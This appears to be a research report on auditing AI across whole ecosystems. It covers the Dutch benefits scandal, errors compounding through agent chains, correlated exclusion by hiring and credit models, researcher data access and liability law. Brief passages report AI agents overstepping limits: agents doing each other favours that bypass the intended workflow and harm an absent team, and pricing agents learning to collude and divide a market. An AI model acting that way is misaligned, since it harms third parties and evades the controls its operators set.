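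Harsh rules caused much of the remaining damage. If a parent forgot to sign a childcare contract, the tax office could demand back all the childcare benefit it had paid. Even a perfectly accurate model would not have spared the family this debt, because the signature was missing. Officials also stopped payments without investigating and ignored evidence that people sent them. PwC concluded that FSV was not the root cause of people's problems. It blamed inconsistent procedures in the benefits department, where it found dozens of ways of handling similar cases.

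The "1x1" tick is the best Dutch example of harm that appeared only when two departments' work was combined. Each department could have passed a check that it used the tick as it understood it, and the mother with the €24,000 debt would still have been treated as guilty. To catch this, an auditor would have had to ask both departments what the tick meant, or trace a few people's cases from one department to the other.

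People may also face several biased systems that share no records. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) lists eight Dutch government systems as discriminatory, including ones for student grants, visas and policing. Most of them put people with a migration background at a disadvantage. The list includes FSV, although officials filled in that register themselves. The list also can't show how often several systems flagged the same person. Finding that out would require linking the agencies' records about individuals, which is what the court objected to in SyRI.

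### Compensation and successor systems

The Dutch privacy regulator fined the tax office €3.7 million over FSV in April 2022, a record at the time, according to Computable's *AP legt fiscus recordboete op voor zwarte lijst* (2022). The government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it had wrongly accused in the childcare scandal. People who had only spent too long under supervision because of FSV were to get €375, or €750 if the register also held sensitive or criminal data about them.

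A bill, the *Wet onverplichte tegemoetkoming onterechte afwijzing buitengerechtelijke schuldregeling*, would compensate people if the tax office or the benefits department wrongly refused to cooperate in an out-of-court debt settlement. They could not be paid without a new law, partly because the tax office had no legal basis for collecting information on what they owed to others.

Computable reported that the tax office planned a temporary replacement for FSV but shelved it after the regulator criticised it as not lawful or transparent enough. NL Times' *Benefits agency re-examining 460 fraud cases over illegally collected data* reports that another agency, the UWV, which pays unemployment and disability benefits, fed its fraud algorithm data it had illegally collected from visitors to its websites. The UWV reopened 460 cases in which people had been fined, lost benefits or had to repay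 them. The responsible minister declined to publish the algorithm's criteria but offered to inform parliament in confidence.

The benefits department has since developed a new model to choose which claims officials examine. The state secretary responsible, Palmen-Schlangen (2025), wrote to parliament in May that the model's selection criteria were effective and would prevent it from unfairly selecting some groups more often. An independent audit could test that claim by looking at whom the model selects. It would also need to follow those people to find out whether another department treats their selection as proof of fraud.

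## Errors that pass from one AI system to the next

An official in the Dutch collection department could have called the benefits department to ask what a tick in the fraud register meant. When one AI system takes its input directly from another, there may be no person in between who could ask, and the second system usually can't check what it receives.

### How a remark about stress becomes a formal report

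*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that offers mental health support to a company's staff. An employee types "I'm feeling overwhelmed". The system looks up the employee's recent messages, which mention project deadlines and late-night work. An outside firm's service then classifies the situation as a mental health crisis. This triggers a crisis plan, and a language model writes a therapeutic reply. The employee was only briefly stressed, but the company now has a high-priority mental health case and a formal report.

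Each component in this hypothetical example could have passed its own audit. Suppose staff send 10,000 messages a month, ten of them from people in a real crisis. A detector that catches all ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest is 99% accurate, but it raises about 100 false alarms. These false alarms may do little harm if a counsellor reads each flagged message first. But if the next component files a report every time, about 100 of the 110 reports will be wrong.

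Neumann and Singh argue that the usual audits struggle with such chains because the components affect one another. The messages about late nights may make an ordinary remark look like a crisis, even though neither the database nor the detector is faulty. An auditor who tests the detector on single messages would miss this.

Each firm also sees only its own part. The employer may run the server, while a second company runs the detector and a third trained the language model. Publishing the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, helps an auditor inspect the model but not the software around it.

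The chain can also change while it runs. The crisis plan starts only if the detector raises an alarm, so a test that never triggers an alarm will miss everything that follows. Newer systems may choose which outside services to use for each task.

The case against auditing the finished application is weaker. Neumann and Singh accept that such an audit can reveal that something went wrong, but say it often can't show why. An auditor who read only the chatbot's sympathetic replies would miss the problem. Sending in a thousand ordinary complaints about work and counting the resulting reports would reveal it, but tracing the cause would still require access to the other firms' components.

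### Why multiplying error rates can mislead

Small error rates can add up over a long chain. If each step is right 95% of the time, a four-step chain is right 81.5% of the time (0.95⁴), and a ten-step chain 59.9%. These figures assume that one wrong step makes the final result wrong, that no later step corrects the error, and that errors at different steps are unrelated.

Errors are often related, even among unconnected models. The effect of related errors depends on whether the steps do the work or check it. The table compares a chain of four working steps, each wrong in 5% of cases, with a series of three checks, each missing 20% of errors.

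| How the failures fall | Cases that four working steps get right | Errors that pass all three checks |
|---|---|---|
| Never all on the same cases, with as little overlap as possible | 80% | 0% |
| Independently | 81.5% | 0.8% |
| Always on the same cases | 95% | 20% |

If the working steps in a chain all fail on the same cases, the chain is more reliable than the product of the steps' success rates, because the other cases pass every step without error. But when three checks all miss the same errors, the second and third add nothing. If each check misses 20% of errors, someone who multiplies the three rates would get 0.8% and could believe that the system is 25 times safer than it is.

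### Following wrong figures through a chain

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) measured what happens to errors in a chain of four AI programs that write financial reports. The first extracts figures from company filings, the second calculates changes and ratios, the third writes the text and the fourth reviews it. In one example, the first program gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion when it was $63.1 billion. The second uses the wrong figure to calculate an 8.3% rise, and the third attributes the rise to supply chain disruption. The fourth has no source documents and approves the report because it is internally consistent.

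Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong numbers in the first program's answers to 140 questions. They then asked GPT-4o to look for suspicious claims at each stage, without giving it the source documents. It caught 72.0% of the errors in the first program's output but only 50.9% in the final report. Some of this decline may be harmless, because a later program can drop a wrong number from the text. In a separate run without checks, only 60.7% of the errors reached the final report.

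In another run, an automatic check followed each of the first three programs. Each check compared the figures with reference values and passed corrections on. The checks missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of the errors. Multiplying these rates predicts that 10.6% of the errors, or about 37, would get past all three checks, but about 80 did. The second and third checks together caught only about five errors that the first had missed.

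With the checks in place, 16.2% of the errors remained in the final reports, compared with a predicted 10.6%. Singh and Pawar attribute the difference to rounding, unit conversions and changes in how numbers were written. If one check can't match "$71.2 billion" to "71.2B", a check at the next stage that uses the same method is likely to fail too, which would explain why the three checks missed so many of the same errors.

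Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one, because a single check at the end left 58.4% of the errors in place. But they designed that check to detect errors without correcting them, so a much better result was unlikely. Their stronger finding is that the first check, made while the figures were still easy to compare with their source, accounted for nearly all the improvement. The rates come from planted errors and mostly older models, so they don't show how often current systems make such mistakes.

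Later systems can also correct what they receive. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares runs of the same tasks with and without a planted error, using three language models and six ways of connecting several copies of a model. A copy might adopt the error, revise it or reject it. Different combinations of these responses could lead to the same final answer, so a test that marks only the answer can't distinguish a system that corrects errors from one that was lucky.

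Yu and colleagues measured how each copy responded to errors, then combined the measurements according to how the copies were connected. The result predicted how strongly errors would affect the final output, with an average rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 means the predicted ranking was exactly right. A regression that predicted the effect directly had a correlation of 0.47. An evaluator can therefore learn a good deal about a whole system by testing its components individually, provided the evaluator knows how they are connected and can read what passes between them. The researchers controlled their entire system, but an auditor of the workplace chatbot would need three companies to cooperate.

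### Agents that are safe alone but not together

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task, acts through tools such as email or a payment system, and adjusts its plan based on the results. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, argues that failures among interacting agents "do not decompose across individual agents". If so, finding that each agent is safe would not establish that the group is safe.

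Gao (2026), in *EAIR*, describes a case in which several customer service agents each issue a credit within their own limits but together exceed the company's cap on compensation. Suppose the cap is $200 per customer and each agent may give up to $80. A customer complains separately about a late parcel, a damaged item and a billing error, and receives $80 from a different agent each time. The company has then paid $240. Gao found recurring failures in simulated company workflows where agents had different roles and information.

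Human staff without a shared record would make the same mistake, and the ordinary remedy is a running total that every agent must check. A company that controls all the agents can add one itself. Reid and colleagues point out that agents from different organisations need shared rules, and that the open internet has no central authority to impose them.

Agents can also cause harm by being helpful. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports experiments in which agents with separate objectives often did each other favours, even without an explicit incentive to cooperate. The rules permitted each action, but the favours bypassed the intended workflow and sometimes caused avoidable harm to a team that wasn't present. Restricting agents to their own tasks worked better than only telling them to redirect requests.

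### A market run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents that bargained for different people over real belongings. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told its model Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and each had a $100 budget. Agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. In the market whose results counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

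Three other markets ran at the same time for comparison. In two of the four markets, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences were substantial, since the median price was $12. One broken folding bike sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku, with the same buyer and seller.

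Anthropic also reports an average price of $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent and $18.63 when both agents were Opus. Those averages may cover different goods, so the comparisons of the same item are more informative.

The people with the weaker model did not seem to notice. Participants rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku deals. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively did not significantly affect prices after adjusting for the higher asking prices those sellers had set.

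Testing a Haiku agent alone could have confirmed that it followed instructions and completed sales, but its disadvantage depended on who it was negotiating with. The experiment is limited evidence of harm because one colleague's loss was another's gain and the participants were volunteers at an AI company. A person with a poor human negotiator would also lose money to someone with a better one.

In the simulated market of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), buyers' agents tended to choose the first proposal they received, so the order of search results became critical. If many customers' agents did this, a good restaurant that replied slowly could lose most of those customers. Testing an agent with a single offer would not reveal this tendency.

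### Which risks researchers have observed

Much of the literature on interacting agents describes what might happen. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) draws its list of risks from earlier publications and two invented scenarios. One is an electricity network in which trading agents copy one another or keep prices high without an explicit agreement. The other is a welfare system in which a form of social scoring emerges from the agents' interactions.

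Experiments support some of these fears. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which agents acting as competing firms learned, without being told to collude, to divide a market between them and earn more than they would have by competing. It cites another in which groups of agents developed collective biases that single agents did not show. These results make the electricity scenario more plausible, but they don't show that it has happened. The welfare and workplace chatbot scenarios remain conjectures.

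Companies have also had few opportunities to observe such failures. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms and found that, as of mid-2026, organisations rarely connected agents deliberately. When a customer service system used several agents, one typically passed the whole request to another and stopped, which left little room for misunderstanding. The main exception was programming, where an agent may divide a task among several others. Consumers' agents were also starting to use companies' services. The lack of evidence of widespread harm is therefore only weak reassurance about what would happen if such encounters were common.

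### How often audits look beyond one component

Current safety tests do little to help predict these interactions. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models through four agent safety tests and found no evidence that the tests ranked the models alike. The agreement score was 0.10, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means complete agreement. None of the tests focused on interactions between agents, so even a model that did well on all four might behave badly in a group.

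*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews the literature on audits that examine how an AI system's parts work together, or how the system fits with its surroundings or with other systems. Of the 4,259 documents screened, 58 (1.4%) made this a central concern. That percentage is not the share of AI audits that look beyond one component, because the initial search also returned 1,443 duplicates and papers about using AI to audit other things.

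In a 2025 study cited by Davis and colleagues, Rismani and colleagues found that 57.3% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% targeted the full system.

Of the 58 documents, 65.5% proposed or outlined a method without applying an existing one, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. In aviation, by contrast, independent auditors must test how an aircraft's systems work together. Only about a quarter of the AI audits discussed bringing in outside vendors, and model providers rarely worked with the companies using their models to trace the whole chain. The searches ended in November 2024 and relied mainly on academic databases, so the review may have missed newer work and audits inside companies.

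The review's broadest category covers AI systems that feed into one another but not separate systems that judge the same person, so an audit could fall into that category and still miss systemic exclusion. One of the 58 documents, an audit of pymetrics by Wilson and colleagues (2021), covered only a single product, which Davis and colleagues attribute to a lack of access to the company's other tools.

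## Data and methods for evaluating many systems together

The first step in an ecosystem-level evaluation is to choose an area of life in which one good result would solve a person's problem. Car loans in one city would work, because a borrower needs only one loan. "Financial services" is too broad, because a savings account can't replace a refused loan. One bank's loans are too narrow, since borrowers can go elsewhere.

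The evaluator then lists the lenders that local people apply to, along with the vendor, model and credit bureau behind each one. Two lenders may run the same model under different names. Bommasani and colleagues looked for shared hiring models by checking whether the same model ID appeared at different employers. This check would miss a model stored under two IDs. They also had to correct records that gave several employers the same ID, because a person rejected by two companies could have looked like someone rejected twice by one.

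Once the list is complete, the evaluator records each person's results in an outcome matrix, counts the people with no good result, and compares that number with the independence baseline. Finally, the evaluator looks for causes, which is easiest if they can rerun the models with one thing changed.

### Three lenders and 200 borrowers

Suppose an evaluator has the credit files of 200 people from when they applied for car loans some years ago. All 200 got a loan and repaid it, so when three lenders run the files through their current models, each refusal counts as a mistake.

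| Who refuses | Borrowers |
|---|---|
| No lender | 110 |
| Lender A only | 8 |
| Lender B only | 16 |
| Lender C only | 24 |
| A and B | 6 |
| A and C | 8 |
| B and C | 10 |
| All three | 18 |

Of 200 people, lender A refuses 40, B refuses 50 and C refuses 60. If their refusals were independent, about three people would be refused by all three lenders (0.20 × 0.25 × 0.30 = 1.5%). The actual number is 18, or 9%.

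Many borrowers would not try all three lenders. A and B refuse 24 of the same people, A and C refuse 26, and B and C refuse 28. A borrower who applies to two lenders chosen at random therefore has, on average, a 13% chance of getting no loan.

All three lenders buy their files from the same credit bureau, so the evaluator tests whether this is a cause by running the 200 people again with files from a second bureau. Eleven of the 18 now get at least one approval, but four other people lose all of theirs, so the number with no approvals falls from 18 to 11. The choice of bureau determined whether those 15 people could borrow. Moving every lender to the second bureau would help some people and shut out others, so the evaluator should also test what happens when the lenders use different bureaus. Seven people get no loan with either bureau's files, which needs another explanation, such as similar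 models or a gap that appears in both files.

The test included only people who had received a loan, because the evaluator could not otherwise learn who repaid. This left out anyone whom every lender had refused at the time, so the true rate of exclusion among creditworthy people is probably higher than 9%.

### What each source of data leaves out

The lenders example uses a panel, a fixed set of test cases that the evaluator runs through every model. Evaluators can also use surveys, fictitious applicants or linked records of real decisions.

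| Source | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Linked records | How often real people got nothing from the systems they tried | Applications outside the linked systems, and applications nobody made |
| A panel | How every model treats the same people, and what changes if an input changes | Where people really apply, and what staff do with the model's output |
| Fictitious applicants | How employers respond to applicants whose qualifications the researchers have set | Which program or person made each decision |
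| Surveys | A person's whole search, including the decision to give up | Which systems refused the person, and why |

A panel gives everyone the same number of chances, but it requires that every model be able to use the same information. The models from pymetrics all used the same game results, but a vendor that reads résumés could not use them. To compare hiring products from several vendors, an evaluator would need volunteers to take every vendor's test.

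Researchers can use fictitious applicants to test systems without a vendor's cooperation. Unlike the experiment by Kline and colleagues, a study of systemic exclusion should vary the applicants' qualifications and send each applicant to many employers, to show whether well-qualified applicants also get no replies. Critics have questioned the ethics of deceiving employers in this way. The method is also hard to use where applicants must play games, or for loans, because a fictitious borrower has no credit file for a lender to check.

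A survey can follow people across every vendor and include those who applied to employers with no screening software. But a person who never heard back may not know whether a program or a recruiter rejected the application. People may also forget applications, especially after a long search.

These sources are more useful together. Researchers could use a survey to find how many employers people in an occupation usually try, then use a panel to estimate how many of those people would be rejected by every model if they faced that many. Linked records could show whether the estimate holds for real applicants.

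### People who keep applying

Records of people who applied many times can exaggerate exclusion, because successful people stop applying. Suppose 1,000 people have an independent 50% chance of success on each application, and each stops after one success or four refusals. About 125 people make a fourth application, and about 62 of those fail. Half of the people with four applications were therefore refused every time, although the baseline predicts only 6.25%. The excess comes entirely from who kept applying, not from any link between the employers' decisions.

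This may explain part of the excess in the pymetrics records, although the effect must have been much weaker there, because only 10% of people with four applications got no recommendation. To avoid the problem, an evaluator can take everyone who starts looking in a particular month and follow them until they succeed or stop. In the example, 62 of the original 1,000 people end with nothing, which matches the baseline.

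An evaluator can count the people who are excluded, but can't say how many should have been accepted unless some deployers accept a random sample of those they would normally reject. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) points out that correct answers may also arrive late, as when a loan takes years to repay. The paper recommends monitoring systems continuously and stating how uncertain each result is.

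That uncertainty is large for small groups. Suppose 30 of the 200 borrowers belong to a minority, and all three lenders refuse five of them (17%), compared with 13 of the other 170 (8%). The minority's rate is about twice as high, but with only 30 people, the data are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 34%. Bommasani and colleagues tested a position for adverse impact on a racial group only if at least 30 applicants had stated their race, so they had to leave out many positions.

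### How much exclusion is too much

There is no agreed threshold for systemic exclusion, and its ratio to the independence baseline would be a poor basis for one. In the lenders example, 9% of good borrowers can't get a loan, which is six times the baseline. If each lender refused half of all good borrowers, and 25% were refused by all three, the rate would be twice the baseline of 12.5%. A regulator who looked only at the ratio would conclude that the market had improved, although almost three times as many good borrowers had no loan.

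Past results are also not much of a guide to how much shared failure is acceptable, because a typical level is not necessarily an acceptable one. Toups and colleagues found that the share of cases every commercial system got wrong was often about half the error rate of the best system. In the lenders example, every lender refuses 18 of the 40 people Lender A refuses, or 45%, which would be fairly typical.

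Vadlamani and colleagues use COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether people in the US justice system will reoffend, to illustrate what happens without an agreed standard. ProPublica reported that the tool's false positive rates differed by race. The developer replied that it met another definition of fairness, which requires a given score to mean the same risk for every group. The two sides disagreed about what to measure, so better data could not have settled the dispute.

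A regulator could set a limit on the total share of people excluded and treat a breach as a reason to investigate, much as US agencies have used the four-fifths rule. The limit should be lower where exclusion does more damage, so it might be lower for rented homes than for voice assistants. Evaluators would also need a large enough sample to apply it. If the limit for car loans were 12%, an exclusion rate of 9% among 200 borrowers would be inconclusive, because the true rate could plausibly be between about 6% and 14%. The same rate among 2,000 borrowers would narrow the range to about 8% to 10%, and the market would pass.

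### Who can link the records

Vendors and credit bureaus can already follow people from one deployer to another. A hiring vendor that gives each applicant a single ID, as pymetrics did, can follow applicants only among its own clients. A credit bureau's file on a person lists many of the lenders that checked it after an application and the accounts the person later opened. A check with no new account suggests a refusal, but the borrower may have turned the offer down, or the lender may have used another bureau.

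Government records of hiring are much less useful for this purpose. US companies with at least 100 employees send the EEOC an annual report, the EEO-1, on the demographics of their staff. The report gives only totals and leaves out rejected applicants, so the agency can't use it to find out whether two companies rejected the same person.

Outside researchers usually have the least access to AI systems. Vadlamani and colleagues list the groups that audit these systems, from a company's own staff, who can examine its models and training data, to academics and campaign groups, who can usually only submit inputs and look at the outputs. They conclude that no single group can see everything. Even a company's own auditors would not have access to its competitors' decisions.

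### What the hiring study proposes

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that US agencies consider using their investigative powers to obtain vendors' records. This is the most practical of their proposals because vendors have already linked applicants across employers. However, they note that it is legally difficult because agencies enforcing discrimination law can investigate unequal treatment by race, age or sex, but the people every employer rejects may have none of these in common.

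If privacy rules prevent agencies from linking even coded records, the researchers suggest using the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of US households that tracks unemployment and how long people have been looking for work. Longer searches in occupations where most employers use one vendor would be a reason to look more closely, but weak evidence on their own, since a recession or a shortage of local jobs can also lengthen searches.

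The researchers also want agencies to find out how many employers depend on each vendor, partly for reasons other than exclusion. If HireVue's software failed for a long period, hiring could stall at thousands of employers. Competing employers that pool their data through one vendor might also compete less for workers. But an agency could not detect exclusion from market shares alone, because different vendors' models can reject the same people. It would also need a sample of outcomes.

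They also recommend auditing vendors separately for each position, although New York City's guidance on its hiring law appears to tell auditors to combine a vendor's data from several employers.

Finally, they ask legislators to consider requiring vendors to share data with researchers. They know of no workable way to get records like those of pymetrics from other vendors. They cite the European Union's Digital Services Act as a precedent because it requires very large online platforms to open some of their data to researchers.

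### How Europe's access rule has worked

Under the Digital Services Act, researchers can ask a platform directly for public data, such as posts. For other data, Article 40(4) requires them to apply to a national regulator. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, handles most applications because most of the large platforms have their European base in Ireland. Its guide, *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, lists seven conditions. Applicants must, for example, belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, be able to protect the data, and publish their results free of charge. They must also show that they need the data to study a systemic risk in the EU, a category that includes discrimination and harm to elections.

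The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. The regulator has 80 working days to decide on an application, though it can extend this. If it approves the application, it sends the platform a formal request specifying which data to provide, how and by when. The platform can ask for changes, but commercial considerations do not automatically justify a refusal. The regulator may instead require tighter security, which is a sensible answer to the objection that a hiring vendor's data would reveal trade secrets.

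The second route has produced very little so far. Its application portal opened in October 2025, and regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports that none had succeeded by mid-September, citing a conference talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute.

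In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their team's early application to study paid political content on TikTok. They applied on the day the portal opened and received a rejection almost four months later for failing five of the seven conditions. The regulator did not accept even their proof that they worked at universities, because the documents were not in one of its official languages. They had prepared the application like a research grant, and concluded that it needed to be prepared like a legal case, with help from their universities' lawyers and security staff. They also accept some of the blame, because they applied before the regulators had published much of their guidance.

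Access to public data varies widely between platforms. Researchers' reports to an independent tracker, which Bruns describes elsewhere on his Snurblog, suggest that X rejected about three-quarters of requests and TikTok approved about three-quarters. The Commission has enforced this part of the law and fined X. In July 2026 it accepted X's plan to improve transparency and researchers' access, and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

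The law would be of limited use for studying hiring or credit even if it worked smoothly. It covers LinkedIn and, since August 2026, ChatGPT (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), but its strictest rules apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The vendor pymetrics assessed about 3.4 million people worldwide in four years, so a similar vendor would fall far below that threshold while still deciding which applicants some very large employers considered. A hiring version of the law would need a threshold based on something else, such as the number of people a vendor assesses each year or the number of employers it serves.

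Researchers must also apply separately for each platform they want to study. Even if every application succeeded, researchers couldn't build an outcome matrix unless the companies used matching codes for the same person. A law meant to reveal systemic exclusion would have to let one application cover several companies and name a body to match their records.

### What companies might stop recording

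Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results may discourage other vendors from sharing data. The vendor pymetrics volunteered its records, which led to headlines about racial bias that a competitor would have avoided by refusing all requests for data.

Compulsory access would remove that advantage, but companies could still collect less data. Employers that used pymetrics decided whether it could ask applicants about their race. An employer that expects outsiders to look for racial gaps has a reason not to allow the question. A law on access would therefore also have to specify which results and characteristics companies must record and how long they must keep them, which would increase the amount of sensitive data they hold.

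### Keeping a linked register from becoming a blacklist

Records of the refusals each person has received could harm the people they are meant to protect. An employer that learned an applicant had been rejected by nine other companies might reject that person without reading further. Dutch officials used the FSV register similarly when they treated suspicions as proof of fraud. The danger is greatest if somebody can look up a person by name, which an evaluator never needs to do.

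The agreement between pymetrics and the researchers' university is an example of how to reduce that risk. pymetrics replaced applicants' names with coded IDs, and the university promised not to knowingly do anything that would let anyone identify the applicants. The university had to encrypt the data, give access only to team members who needed it, and log that access. It could not share the data with anyone else or use them for another purpose, and had to delete them within 24 hours of the end of the agreement. A university ethics board also reviewed the research.

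To link records from several vendors, each vendor could use the same secret key to turn an applicant's email address into a code. The same address would always produce the same code, so an independent body could match the records without seeing the address. That body would then replace the codes with new ones before researchers saw the results. A separate organisation should hold the key, because anyone with both the key and the matched records could look up a known address. Some matches would fail because people may use different addresses for different applications.

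Codes don't make the data anonymous. If an employer rejected only one person for a particular job on 3 March, it could find that person's row and see every other employer's decision about them. The researchers should therefore see months instead of exact dates, and employers should have no access to individual rows.

A secure research room gives further protection because the records stay on a system that the researchers do not control. The EU regulation calls this a secure processing environment. If a regulator requires one, its operator must give each researcher a unique identity, restrict them to the approved data, log their access and provide enough computing power for the research. Staff could check results before releasing them and withhold tables with very small counts. That would protect individuals but could hide the exclusion of a small group, so the operator might let a regulator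 see figures that it could not publish.

Secure rooms also make it easier to check published findings. The pymetrics researchers' access ended on 31 December 2025, months before their paper came out, and they had to delete their copy of the data. Another team that doubted the results would need the company's permission to start again. If the records had stayed in a secure room for a few more years, that team could have rerun the analysis there without copying them.

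## Who is responsible when no single system fails its audit

Suppose a woman applies to ten employers, all of which screen applicants with the same vendor's models, and none of them interviews her. A body that linked the employers' records could show that many other people are in the same position. To get help, she would also need a law that makes somebody responsible, but the main US and EU laws mostly deal with one employer or one system at a time.

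### Title VII and the 2025 executive order

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In 1971 the Supreme Court held that it also covers disparate impact, where a rule that looks neutral shuts out one group more than others and the employer can't justify it.

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) describes the three steps of a disparate-impact claim. The applicant must first show that the employer uses a "particular employment practice" that causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defence succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

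The woman would have to go through these steps separately for each employer. If the vendor's models have an adverse impact on women at two of the ten employers, she may have a claim against those two but not against the other eight, even if their models rejected her for the same reason. Title VII lets a court treat one employer's whole selection process as a single practice if nobody can separate its parts, but it has no rule for combining the processes of different employers. If the models rejected her for something unrelated to a protected trait, she has no claim against anyone.

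The federal government now wants to narrow these claims further. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, aims to end disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The Office of Legal Counsel's June 2026 opinion would require applicants to prove that the challenged practice caused the disparity, and that outside factors and the employer's other practices did not. It would also presume that aptitude tests and similar selection procedures are related to the job.

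Even under the opinion, employers would remain liable for irrational or arbitrary practices with no plausible connection to the job. That liability might cover the accidental patterns that worry Creel and Hellman, but only if a pattern also shut out one protected group more than others.

Crowell & Moring note that the opinion does not have the force of law, so employers can still face these claims. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that private suits and state-law claims are still possible. Law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue that the opinion misdescribes how the standard of proof works, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). In September, 14 state attorneys general said they still consider the doctrine valid and enforceable. An applicant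 can therefore still sue, but probably without the federal government's help.

### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 applies directly to hiring software. Mills (2026) explains in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* that employers must get an independent bias audit of a tool every year, publish the results and give candidates ten business days' notice before using it. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day. In December 2025 the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", citing misrouted complaints and superficial reviews. Since January 2026 the city has opened its own investigations and issued its first real fines. Employers also have considerable discretion to decide whether the law applies to them, according to research cited by Bommasani and colleagues.

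Under this law, the woman would get a notice from each employer and could read a table of selection rates. The law does not require a tool to reach any particular ratio. The notice must include instructions for requesting a different selection process, if there is one, but the city's rules do not require employers to offer one.

The city's guidance lets a vendor pool data from several employers for a single audit. Pooling can hide adverse impact in particular jobs, but if the vendor left coded applicant IDs in the data, the auditor could count the people whom every employer's model rejected. The city could require selection rates for each position and a count of these systemic rejections for the vendor as a whole.

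Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that a Connecticut law in effect since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. But each employer is still responsible only for its own decisions.

### The EU's AI Act

Software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates is high-risk by default under the EU's AI Act. Bommasani and colleagues think the pymetrics models would probably qualify. The high-risk category also includes most credit scoring and systems that decide who is eligible for public benefits.

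Vendors of high-risk systems must manage the risks, check the training data, keep technical documentation and design each system so that a person can oversee it. Deployers must follow the vendor's instructions, assign someone competent to oversee the system, and tell people when it is being used to make decisions about them. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in it.

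If the woman asked all ten employers for an explanation, each could give her an accurate one, but none would have to find out what happened to her at the other nine.

The vendor is better placed to notice, because it must keep collecting and analysing data on a system's performance after selling it. Where relevant, it must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. A regulator could try to use that requirement to make a vendor compare results across its clients. But "interaction" more naturally means one system affecting another, as when a chatbot passes a message to a crisis detector, so the requirement may not cover ten hiring models that reject the same person without interacting.

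The date from which employers and vendors must comply is also uncertain. Bommasani and colleagues give 2 August 2026, the date in the original act, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for systems of this kind, to December 2027 at the latest.

### Suing the vendor

A suit against the vendor could cover many employers at once. In the leading US case, *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. He sued Workday rather than the companies. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent.

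In June 2026, Judge Lin mostly refused Workday's request to dismiss later additions to the case, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She held that California's discrimination law could apply to applicants and jobs outside the state because Workday had allegedly acted from its California headquarters. If that ruling stands, the law could cover applicants across the country whom a California vendor's software screened out.

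Lin also allowed a disability claim alleging that the software uses "proxy indicators" of illness, such as gaps in someone's work history. Earlier rejections can also cause such gaps, so a tool that penalised gaps could keep excluding someone because other tools had already done so. Workday says the claims are false and that its technology considers only job qualifications.

On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to stop applicants from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. The plaintiffs want to represent people who applied to hundreds of employers over six years, a group that Workday says could number in the millions. More than 15,000 people have also joined an age discrimination claim. Workday says that it made none of the hiring decisions, that two different companies built the three features in dispute,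 and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It also argues that there is no evidence that the features scored most of the 15,000.

Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she sides with Workday on the age claim, those 15,000 people will have to sue individually. That would especially hurt anyone whose complaint is about the combined effect of many rejections, because each employer's settings would become a separate dispute.

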